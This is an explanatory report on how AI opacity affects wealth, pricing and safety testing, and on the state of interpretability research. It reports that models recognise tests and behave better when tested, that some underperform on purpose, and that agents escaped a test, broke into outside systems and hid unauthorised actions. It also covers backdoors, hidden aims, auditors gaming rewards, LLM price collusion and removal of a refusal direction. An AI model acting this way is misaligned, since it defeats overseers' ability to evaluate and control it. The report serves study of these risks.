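Trammell and Patel report that private companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. They attribute the trend to the growing importance of technology whose value outsiders find hard to judge. Large investors can pay experts to examine a private AI company before investing, but a person with $5,000 in savings can't, so small investors often miss a company's fastest growth.

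Tax authorities have to judge the value of models as well. A company can let a subsidiary in a low-tax country own its model and then pay that subsidiary for using it. To decide whether the payment is fair, officials would like to compare it with the price of a similar model, but companies rarely sell their best models outright. Records of usage and revenue would help officials much more than a complete map of the model's neurons, but usage is among the things companies disclose least.

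People who can't prove what harmed them also bear costs that would otherwise reduce the owners' profits. In the earlier example of unchecked AI, other people lost $30 on each task. Over a million tasks, customers and the public would lose $30 million.

### The cost of trial and error

Researchers have no theory of how to build a capable model cheaply, so companies rely on computing power and spend heavily on chips and data centres. They also look for better designs, largely by trial and error. Suppose each large experiment costs $50 million and has a 5% chance of producing a useful improvement. A company that can pay for 40 experiments has an 87% chance of finding at least one improvement, compared with 19% for a company that can pay for four.

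A good theory would make most of those experiments unnecessary and could help smaller companies catch up. However, the largest companies could use the theory too, and they would still have the most chips. If it cut the cost of building a model from $1 billion to $100 million, many more companies could afford one, but the leaders might spend the same $1 billion on a much better model. Whether the theory narrowed the gap would depend on how much customers would pay for the best model when a good one was cheap.

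### High prices without an agreement

AI could also move money from customers to owners by setting prices. American law forbids competitors from agreeing on prices, but it allows a firm to charge a high price that it sets independently. Pricing programs can end up charging cartel prices without any agreement for investigators to find.

Suppose two shops sell a product that costs them $6. If both charge $10, each sells 50 a day and makes $200. If one cuts its price to $9, it sells 90 that day and makes $270. The other shop's program responds by charging $7, the first shop has to match it, and each then sells 60 a day and makes $60. The price cut earns the first shop an extra $70 once and costs it $140 on every later day. A program can learn from its profits that undercutting doesn't pay, particularly if its rival's software reacts within minutes.

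Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer tested this in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) by having GPT-4 set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. It could see earlier prices but couldn't communicate with the rival firm. Nobody told it to collude, yet prices settled well above the competitive level. Prices were higher when the instructions warned against undermining profitability than when they mentioned that undercutting a rival usually brings more sales. A shopkeeper could easily write the warning about profitability without intending to overcharge anyone.

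Later tests suggest such pricing may be fragile. Keppo, Li and colleagues, in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), found that prices fell closer to the competitive level when there were more competitors, or when the models differed in how patient they were instructed to be or in what data they could see. Real firms usually differ in these ways, so simulations with two identical sellers probably overstate the danger. But if many shops bought the same pricing service, much of that protection would disappear.

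Evidence from real markets comes mainly from older software. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examined German petrol stations and inferred which stations had adopted pricing programs from changes in their pricing patterns. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them had adopted one. This is what one would expect if the programs had learned not to undercut each other, though it doesn't show what happened inside them.

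AI systems don't have to be opaque to keep prices high. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues found that programs much simpler than large language models learned to do this by punishing price cuts. Those programs stored what they had learned in a table that anyone could read. A readable table makes it easier to prove how the programs behave, but customers would still pay the same high price. If a large language model sets high prices, investigators may be unable to tell whether it is avoiding a price war or has misjudged demand, but they can still test whether it punishes price cuts by simulated rivals.

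### Cheap models and benefits that income figures miss

AI companies may find it hard to keep the gains for themselves. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 on a common test fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only some months behind the leading closed ones, so a company can charge a high price for a unique ability only briefly.

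Barr thinks AI could become "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity", much as the internet did, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). IANS's *US* (2026) reports that he also thinks competition has kept access to AI relatively broad so far. Even if models are cheap, wealth may still go to whoever owns the chips, or to large firms that use AI to take business from small ones. An open-weight model is free to download, but running a large one for millions of customers still takes a lot of hardware.

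Much of what people gain from AI never appears in income statistics. A student who uses a free chatbot instead of a tutor may be much better off, but nobody's measured income rises. In 2025, the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated such benefits by asking Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average was $98, which comes to roughly $97 billion a year for about 82 million adult users. People may not know their own answer very precisely, but even half that amount would be a large benefit, and most of it is free to users.

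AI could also narrow the gaps between workers. Barr describes an experiment in which college-educated professionals wrote short reports and analyses. With AI, they took 40% less time and their work was 18% better, and those who had done worst without it improved most. But people who are already doing well are often the best placed to benefit. In a Federal Reserve survey, 43% of workers with a graduate degree had used AI in the previous month, compared with 10% of those with no more than a high school education.

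### Who would own the understanding

If researchers could fully explain today's models, the same people would still own the models, the chips and the shares, so most of the wealth would stay where it is. Customers could compare models more easily, victims could trace their losses, and investigators could show why a pricing program did not cut its prices. Each of these changes would take some money away from the owners.

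Other effects of understanding AI better would favour its owners. While people have to check AI's outputs, more AI makes good checkers more valuable, just as more hammers make hands more valuable. If firms understood the models well enough to do without checkers, AI would become a better substitute for labour. If the elasticity of substitution between the two rose above 1, further investment in AI would increase capital's share of income. Companies could also sell their models for medical and financial work that is now too risky to automate.

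The effect of an explanation on the concentration of wealth would depend largely on who had it. If researchers published it, smaller companies could learn how the best models work and build cheaper versions. If a developer kept it as a trade secret, only that developer could repair its models' faults or promise customers that the models were safe, and it could charge more for doing so. It would also gain a greater advantage over buyers and tax authorities.

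As an invented example, suppose AI moves $100 billion a year from everyone else to the owners of a few companies. An explanation of how the AI works might reduce this to $85 billion if published, or raise it to $110 billion if kept secret. By the formula used for the other harms, the lack of understanding would account for 15% of the transfer in the first case and −10% in the second. Most developers now disclose little, so the second case seems more likely unless a law requires them to publish what they learn or public money pays for the research.

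## Can testing take the place of understanding?

Testing can take the place of understanding when a system does one fixed task and people can later find out whether it did the task well. General-purpose models rarely meet those conditions. Tests catch many common errors but can't rule out rare ones, and they reveal little about a model's effect on jobs or wealth.

### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

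Doctors have often used treatments that nobody could explain. Edward Jenner developed a smallpox vaccine in the 1790s, nearly a century before scientists discovered viruses. The leading theory at the time blamed infectious diseases on foul-smelling fumes. *On AI, Prescription Drugs, and Managing the Risks* (Scherer, 2017) uses this example to argue that a society can manage the risks of things it doesn't understand. Doctors still prescribe tricyclic antidepressants, although pharmacologists have only hypotheses about how these drugs relieve both depression and nerve pain. Patients can take them with reasonable confidence because manufacturers have to test a drug thoroughly before selling it.

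Explanations can also mislead doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that this theory was false. Many researchers expected beta-carotene to help prevent cancer, but in a trial of people at high risk of lung cancer, those who took it developed more lung cancer than those who didn't. About half of the drugs that reach the last stage of trials fail there, though their makers had reasons to expect success. Interpretability researchers can be misled in a similar way, because some of their methods produce convincing explanations of networks that have learned nothing. A hospital would usually do better to choose an AI system with good trial results over one with a plausible explanation.

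But the trial has to test the decision that people will base on the system. Researchers once trained a neural network to estimate which pneumonia patients were likely to die, and it rated patients with asthma as safer than average. This was true of past patients because hospitals usually sent those with asthma straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the estimate to decide whom to send home would have put patients with asthma in danger. The researchers preferred a simpler, less accurate model because they could see and correct how it treated asthma. A trial that compared survival under the old and new ways of choosing patients could also have exposed the problem, but only by putting patients in danger.

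### A trial with 106,000 women

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening offers one of the best examples of an opaque AI system shown to help. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each scan. With AI, the system marked suspicious areas and sorted the scans by whether they needed one radiologist or two.

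The researchers then counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

AI helped radiologists detect a larger share of cancers without more false alarms, and it reduced their workload. The evidence on interval cancers is weaker. Their rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. This result narrowly met the researchers' goal of ruling out an increase of more than 20%.

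Based on the rates, screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without it, but the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Some of the extra cancers might have been found at the next screening without the delay causing harm, or might never have caused symptoms. The results don't show whether women screened with AI lived longer.

The researchers did not need to explain why the AI marked a particular scan, because the comparison group showed what would have happened without it. But the conditions were unusually favourable. The system did one task, a radiologist still read every scan, and doctors later learned about most of the cancers that screening had missed. The researchers also tested only one version of one product, Transpara 1.7.0 (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*).

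### What 30,000 clean tests leave open

Even a perfect test result leaves room for rare failures. If a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After n tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that a model's failure rate is at most about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 30,000 tests, the upper limit is one failure in 10,000 uses. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero.

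For a system with few users, one failure in 10,000 uses may be acceptable. But *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives the expected number of failures as the number of uses multiplied by the failure rate. At a billion uses a day, a model that passed all 30,000 tests could still fail up to 100,000 times a day. To be 95% confident that it would average no more than one failure a day, testers would need to run three billion tests without a failure.

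Independent tests are also harder to get than a large number of answers suggests. The same study collected 9,000 answers from each model, but to only 90 prompts. If all 9,000 had been safe, the rule of three would seem to limit the failure rate to one in 3,000. But if a model's safety depends mainly on the prompt, those answers amount to only 90 tests, and the limit rises to one in 30.

Testers must also decide what counts as a failure. In this study, OpenAI's GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6.10% of the time. Google's Gemma produced almost none, but it failed to refuse 14.14% of the time. Testers could disagree about which model is better, depending on whether they care more about gibberish or missing refusals.

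### Forecasting failures before they happen

Developers can learn more from each test by measuring how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that safety tests usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. The paper's method estimates the probability that each query will produce a harmful answer, even if the answer in the test was safe. Developers can often calculate this from the probabilities the model gives to particular tokens.

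The highest probabilities of a harmful answer tend to grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a one in 10⁸ chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 a one in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has halved from 8 to 4. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest query in 10,000 will have a one in 100 chance, and the riskiest in 100,000 a one in 10 chance. A model that looked safe in a test of 1,000 queries would then be likely to produce a harmful answer soon after release.

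Jones and colleagues used small tests to forecast the risk from much larger numbers of requests for instructions on making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That could give a developer a useful warning, but an aircraft manufacturer would not accept such a wide margin. The forecasts also depend heavily on the ten riskiest queries in the test, and on real users asking the same kinds of question as the testers.

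### Why a chatbot is harder to test than a drug

Real users often ask questions that testers didn't. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) gives the example of safeguards that block a harmful request but fail when someone rephrases it in the past tense. Testers can add past-tense requests once they know about the problem, but they can't list every other rephrasing that might work. A drug company also can't foresee everything patients will do, but it seeks approval for a particular illness and dose.

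A good test score may also be a poor guide to how a model treats people. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well as the originals on standard tests. Scores can also be too high because the test questions were in the training data. Barez and colleagues cite research in which even one copy of a test in that data could inflate a model's score.

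Trials that follow people for years are also too slow for chatbots. The mammography trial enrolled its first participants in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and its results on interval cancers appeared in January 2026. A chatbot's developer would replace the model many times during a trial that long. Developers can rerun automated tests after every update, but these catch only the faults that someone has thought to test for. OpenAI missed the sycophancy in GPT-4o because it had not tested for it.

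A hospital can recreate some of the conditions of a drug trial by approving one version of a model for one task, such as summarising patients' records, and testing each update before using it. It can't do this for the chatbots that patients use on their phones.

Scherer expected courts to demand more testing of systems whose designers can't explain them, but doubted that an approval process like the one for drugs would be practical or effective for AI. Requiring lengthy testing would also favour large companies, as it has in the drug industry, and could therefore help to concentrate wealth.

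### Models that recognise a test

A model may answer differently if it detects signs of a test, whereas a drug has the same chemical effects inside and outside a trial. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. They also cite experiments in which models performed below their ability in tests.

Researchers are still working out how to measure whether a model can tell that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in each of six models, a simple detector could use the model's internal activity to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. Given one prompt of each kind, the detector would pick out the test more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the information is present in the models, but not that it changes their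 answers. The paper also mentions that an outside evaluator declined to judge one advanced model's alignment, meaning whether it would behave as its developers intended, because the model so often remarked that it might be in a test.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) also reports that the most advanced models can often recognise a test, but which model seems best at this can depend on the real conversations chosen for comparison. A supposed test can also turn out to be real. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had acted on real outside systems during what were meant to be practice exercises (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

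Building tests from real conversations can make them harder for a model to recognise. Before releasing a model, OpenAI now replays past conversations and has the new model answer in place of the old one. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the company tried this on four models with about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, it fixed its forecasts of misbehaviour rates before looking at data from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that when the rate of some kind of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast got the direction right 92% of the time. In the replayed conversations, the models showed signs of suspecting a test about as often as they did in real use.

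This is good evidence that realistic tests can predict common misbehaviour. However, predicting the direction of a change is easier than predicting its size, and old conversations can't include uses that nobody has thought of yet. By the rule of three, even 1.3 million conversations without a failure would be compatible with about 2,300 failures a day at a billion daily uses. Outsiders usually can't repeat the exercise because, as OpenAI acknowledges, users' conversations are private and developers generally can't share them.

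### Errors, opinions and the economy

Of the harms considered so far, errors are the easiest to measure in a trial. For example, researchers can randomly assign lawyers to work with or without AI and then check every citation. The main difficulty is the cost of establishing the right answers.

Trials can only partly measure changes in opinion. In the eight-week experiment with hidden political hints, Velez and colleagues estimated a shift of about 1 percentage point, with a margin of error of about 2.7 points. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of participants, reducing it to half a point would take about 28 times as many people, or nearly 90,000. Even then, the researchers would have to choose which opinions to ask about, and a slant that took five years to influence people would not show up in eight weeks. Participants also talk to one another, so a chatbot's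 influence can spread to the comparison group and make the measured effect smaller than the real one.

Effects on the whole economy are harder still to test, because even a perfectly run trial can give the wrong answer. Suppose 100 people apply for 50 jobs, and researchers give half of them an AI system that improves their applications. The 50 people with AI get 30 of the jobs and the other 50 get 20, so AI appears to raise a person's chance of getting a job from 40% to 60%. But if everyone had the system, there would still be only 50 jobs, and each person's chance would be 50%, the same as if nobody had it.

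Researchers also can't randomly assign different owners to the AI industry and see how wealth changes, so they have to compare countries, industries or periods that differ in many other ways. Understanding the models would not solve this problem, because the effects on wealth also depend on employers, investors and laws.

### Watching a model after release

Drug trials miss rare side effects, and AI tests miss rare failures, because both cover too few cases. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular reaction, the drug could still cause it in one patient in 1,000. Health authorities therefore keep collecting reports of side effects after they approve a drug. AI developers can also monitor their models after release, and heavy use makes some rare failures appear quickly. At a billion uses a day, a failure that occurs once in ten million uses on average would occur about 100 times a day.

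Someone has to recognise these failures, though. If a model gave 100,000 dangerous answers in a week, and users noticed 5% of them and reported a tenth of those, the developer would receive 500 reports and might mistake a serious problem for a minor one. Developers can search conversations automatically, but a conversation rarely shows whether the user followed the advice or what happened next. If people run a downloaded model on their own computers, its developer may not see the conversations.

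There is little evidence about how well monitoring and incident reporting reduce harm, partly because there is too little of either to judge, according to Bengio and colleagues. Incidents in 2026 suggest some weaknesses in reporting. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month after discovering that one of its agents had breached an Australian government health statistics website before telling the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its early findings sooner. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test, and did so only when a newspaper asked.

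Incident reports can be useful when investigators follow them up. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a report and let outsiders investigate. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) says that such voluntary investigations have produced concrete lessons about safety, but that their limited scope left important questions open. It concludes that current reporting rules don't reliably get incidents reported, independently investigated or turned into improvements across the industry.

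GovAI recommends that developers also report near misses, in which a model did something unsafe but caused no serious harm. These reports could provide much earlier warning. If one unsafe action in 100 causes serious harm, an authority that hears only about serious harm will miss an average of 99 warnings before its first report.

Even a good reporting system would work better for break-ins than for subtler faults. A company that discovers a break-in can report it, but the users of a slightly biased shopping assistant would not notice anything to report.

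## Is interpretability research gaining on the systems it studies?

Interpretability research has become more useful since 2025 but shows little sign of catching up with the models. Researchers can now look inside a model to check a suspicious test result or to find out why the model misbehaved. They still can't scan a model and conclude that it has no serious flaws. Until they can, people will have to rely largely on testing and monitoring.

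### Amodei's dates

In April 2025, Amodei described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to detect most problems in a model reliably by 2027. He also expected that within five to ten years it would become an "MRI for AI", a scan that could diagnose problems in even very advanced systems. Developers would use it to look for tendencies to lie or seek power, weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit, and gaps in the model's abilities. They would then correct what they found and scan the model again.

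Amodei thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, three to nine years before the mature scan. To gain time, he wanted to restrict exports of AI chips to China, which he thought could give democracies a lead of one or two years. They could use part of that lead to wait for interpretability to improve. But even a two-year wait from 2027 would end in 2029, a year before the earliest date for the scan. Amodei thought partial progress would still help, because each advance in interpretability lets researchers diagnose more problems.

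Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. Researchers had therefore found perhaps 3% of them. They could find more features in the next model and still have found a smaller share of its concepts. If that model contained three times as many concepts and researchers found twice as many features, they would have found 60 million out of three billion, or 2%.

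Anthropic's interpretability team used to work mainly towards a full understanding of neural networks, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has moved towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on catching misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, while continuing some basic research.

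These aims are narrower than detecting most problems reliably, and 18 months from December 2026 is the middle of 2028. The change suggests that Anthropic can't wait for complete tools and has to use partial ones, though it doesn't prove that the company has given up its 2027 goal. Lindsey presents the change as a response to urgent needs, since AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

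### Searching for a planted aim

In 2025, Anthropic ran a blind trial in which teams looked for a flaw planted in a model. One team trained the model to have the hidden aim of pleasing reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The model learned 52 behaviours that served this aim. Anthropic gave the model and a representative sample of its training data to four other teams, who didn't know the aim. After investigating freely for a while, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its root cause.

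Three of the four teams detected the flaw, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work. With so few teams, that result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The teams also saw some of the training data and received an example of the symptoms, help that an auditor of a commercial model might not get.

Neurons can also help auditors find hidden behaviours. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied open models that had gained hidden behaviours through extra training. Some had a backdoor, meaning that they misbehaved only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron with the same neuron in the original model, and the differences helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. This method requires the weights of both versions, which outsiders don't have for the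 leading commercial models.

The neurons worked less well as detectors of harmful text. Shone and Dunlap chose them by reading what activated each neuron and what it contributed to the output, so they needed no labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A company that already has thousands of examples of what it wants to block should probably train a classifier. Neurons may be more useful against a new problem without collected examples.

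Shone and Dunlap also examined "unlearning", in which developers try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, in this case about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. A model treated this way scores badly on a test of that knowledge, so a tester who looked only at the score might wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone. Someone who found the right way to ask might still get it out.

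### Audits before and after a release

Interpretability has already corrected a misleading safety test on a commercial model. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on the model and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. Nanda, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind write in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action when it did.

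Lindsey's team at Anthropic used steering to reduce this effect. Researchers record a model's internal activity on two contrasting prompts, such as one that looks like a test and one that doesn't, and subtract the second record from the first. Subtracting some of this difference from the model's activity while it runs makes the model respond more as it would outside a test. With this change, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in about 8% of cases, failures that the original tests had missed.

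The team didn't need to understand much about the model to do this. But steering can have side effects, and Nanda and colleagues note that it is hard to show that a change in behaviour came from reduced awareness of the test. A useful control would be to subtract an unrelated direction of the same size and see whether that also makes the model misbehave more often.

When auditing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's auditors had a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built it from two copies of the model under study (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). One copy learns to turn a record of internal activity into a written description, and the other learns to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions. Leaving out something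 important makes the reconstruction worse, so the descriptions tend to become more informative.

In the audit, the descriptions revealed cases in which Opus 4.6 represented its situation as a test but didn't mention this in its answers. Training doesn't directly reward the descriptions for accuracy, so a fluent description could be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods. In a separate benchmark, AI agents with the tool investigated a deliberately misaligned model better than agents without it. They could succeed even without seeing the model's training data, which the teams in the 2025 exercise had.

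Anthropic released both models. The tools gave it better evidence for the release decisions, but finding more problems doesn't show how many are left. If an auditor finds five flaws with an old tool and then 20 with a new one, the model might have 21 flaws or 2,000.

Interpretability also has a role after something has gone wrong. Lindsey reports that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. An agent that breaks into a company's computers may have represented the company as part of a simulation, or it may have represented the company as real and carried on anyway. The break-in would look the same from outside in both cases, but developers would need to correct a different fault in each.

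### Useful tools or full understanding?

Google DeepMind's team had changed course before Anthropic's. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that they had turned from reverse-engineering whole networks to solving particular safety problems. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and were disappointed. For example, they had predicted that a detector built from an autoencoder's features would handle unfamiliar inputs better than an ordinary detector, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders were still good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for.

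The team blames part of its slow progress on how it measured success. It had tried to reduce the autoencoders' reconstruction error, but nobody knew how small the error had to be for them to be useful. It now starts from a task with a clear result, such as finding a goal planted in a model or predicting which change to a prompt will stop a bad behaviour. It tries the simplest method first, and more complicated ones only if that fails. The steering direction that worked on Sonnet 4.5 came from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of research on them.

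Nanda and colleagues also describe obstacles to full understanding that more effort might not remove. One is "self-repair", in which other parts of a network compensate when researchers switch off the part they are studying. Suppose a part normally adds 6 points to the score of the right answer, but other parts make up 5 of them when it is off. The score drops by only 1, so the part looks unimportant. Agents are harder still to understand because they work through many steps and use outside tools. The team wants its research to be useful within about ten years, and it gives special weight to the chance that human-level AI will arrive within two to five. It still regards full reverse-engineering as one reasonable bet among several.

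The OpenAI researcher Leo Gao defended that bet in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares pragmatic methods to finding a bug by printing a few of a program's values at a time, and ambitious ones to using a debugger. A debugger lets programmers inspect the whole program as it runs, and can show them at once that several of their assumptions were wrong. Gao also argues that future AI will probably be very different from today's models, and that researchers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of knowing when it will stop working.

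Gao points to progress on small models. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, which together have more than 1,500 channels. OpenAI has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but it did so by training new models with far fewer connections, so the comparison partly reflects models that are easier to interpret. Gao hopes this approach could lead to a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, a language model from 2018, and that this would teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2. However, every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests of an explanation that researchers have devised.

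One reader replied that no person could hold all the details of a large model in mind, and that being certain of the answer to even one question about it would require proof that nothing hidden elsewhere in the model could change that answer. Another reader thought the pragmatic approach was limited, because a model trained until a detector stops finding bad behaviour may learn to behave badly in ways the detector misses. Methods based on a deeper understanding might let developers correct the cause of the behaviour, and might be harder for a model to learn to evade.

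Both sides want some researchers to pursue each approach, and they disagree mainly about where an additional researcher would do the most good. The results so far favour the pragmatic side, since a partial understanding was enough to correct the tests of Sonnet 4.5. But Gao's concern about future models remains, because nobody knows whether the same method will work on a model that reasons very differently.

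### The case that the search is misguided

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott are more pessimistic. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they argue that neural networks, like the weather, are complex systems whose behaviour comes from countless weak interactions. Meteorologists forecast rain without following every molecule. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could condense a leading model's terabytes of weights into a paragraph, a roughly billionfold reduction. A summary that short would also leave out the unusual cases, where safety problems often occur.

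They also think the field has a poor record. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a network, barely changed when researchers set some of its layers to random values. In the language model BERT, a neuron seemed to respond to one clear pattern in one collection of sentences and to a different pattern in another. DeepMind researchers spent months explaining how the 70-billion-weight model Chinchilla did one task, but the parts they had identified explained less when the format of the task changed slightly.

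Hendrycks and Hiscott would prefer researchers to study broad patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering. Hendrycks helped to develop it, so he has a stake in the argument. They wrote in May 2025 that the returns from interpretability had been "roughly nonexistent", which would be hard to maintain after the Sonnet 4.5 audit. But the method that worked in that audit altered a broad pattern of activity rather than tracing a circuit, much as they had recommended.

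Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. Potts adds that biologists haven't given up on understanding living things. This is a good reason to keep trying, but it doesn't answer the objection about length. Biologists understand a lot about cells and still can't predict exactly what a particular animal will do next.

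Potts largely agreed with the sceptics about safety. He thought that most improvements had come from behavioural testing, adjustments to training and good software design. No public evidence showed that interpretability had helped anyone notice or correct GPT-4o's sycophancy. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on a huge amount of adversarial testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for when tests start to fail. He wrote this in August 2025, before Anthropic published its audit of Sonnet 4.5, in which a test failed and interpretability researchers helped to correct it.

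### Agents and money

AI agents could make the research much faster. At ten minutes per neuron, one person would need about 38 working years to study every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, while a thousand agents working day and night would need just over three days. Cammarata expects researchers to test explanations with experiments "at agentic scale", and reports similarly readable neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. If that is right, bigger models will require more work but not necessarily a harder kind of work, and agents could do much of it.

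Researchers would still have to check the agents' findings. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to look for hidden behaviours in other models by questioning them. Under two early reward schemes, it learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare pairs of investigations, and they added models with no hidden behaviours. The small auditor went on to match the much larger Opus 4.6. It didn't examine the models' internals, but an agent that explains neurons could also learn to produce explanations that score well without being accurate.

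Interpretability is also attracting money. OpenAI explored buying the interpretability startup Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while their staff were struggling to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. Longterm Wiki puts the major AI companies' annual investment in interpretability at more than $100 million, so $5 billion would fund up to 50 years of research at that rate. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that only 30 to 60 people worked full-time on pragmatic interpretability.

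### Hidden reasoning, closed models and false confidence

Models' written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable guide to their behaviour, the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026. Lindsey cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Interpretability therefore has to improve just to replace information that developers used to get by reading that reasoning.

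Closed models slow interpretability research outside the companies that own them. testingthewaters points out that outsiders don't know whether the findings about readable neurons apply to the leading companies' models, whose designs are secret, though some of the findings probably do. Access to training data matters too. Ai2, a research institute that had published a model's training materials, reports that Goodfire traced the model's unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and tested ways to correct it. Independent researchers couldn't repeat that work on ChatGPT or Claude without the companies' help.

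Progress in interpretability can even make people less safe. Barez and colleagues warn that it could aid malicious use, take resources from other safety work, and create false confidence. Suppose behavioural testing catches 70% of a model's serious flaws and a new scan catches 50%, independently of each other. A company that used both would miss 15%, compared with 30% from testing alone. But if it believed the scan caught nearly everything and stopped testing, it would miss 50%.

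### What faster progress would change

Faster progress would help most against false information, because developers could scan every update for sycophancy or a political slant before releasing it. But propagandists could use the same research. Nanda and colleagues mention a finding that a single direction in a model's activity controls whether it refuses a request, and anyone with the weights can remove that direction.

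Better interpretability would probably affect jobs mainly by displacing workers sooner, because employers could check AI's work more cheaply. Its effect on wealth would depend largely on who owned the methods. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published their code and trained versions of their tool for popular open models, so small companies and universities can use them. If a leading AI company bought a startup such as Goodfire, the startup's researchers would probably get to study a leading closed model but might publish less of what they learned.

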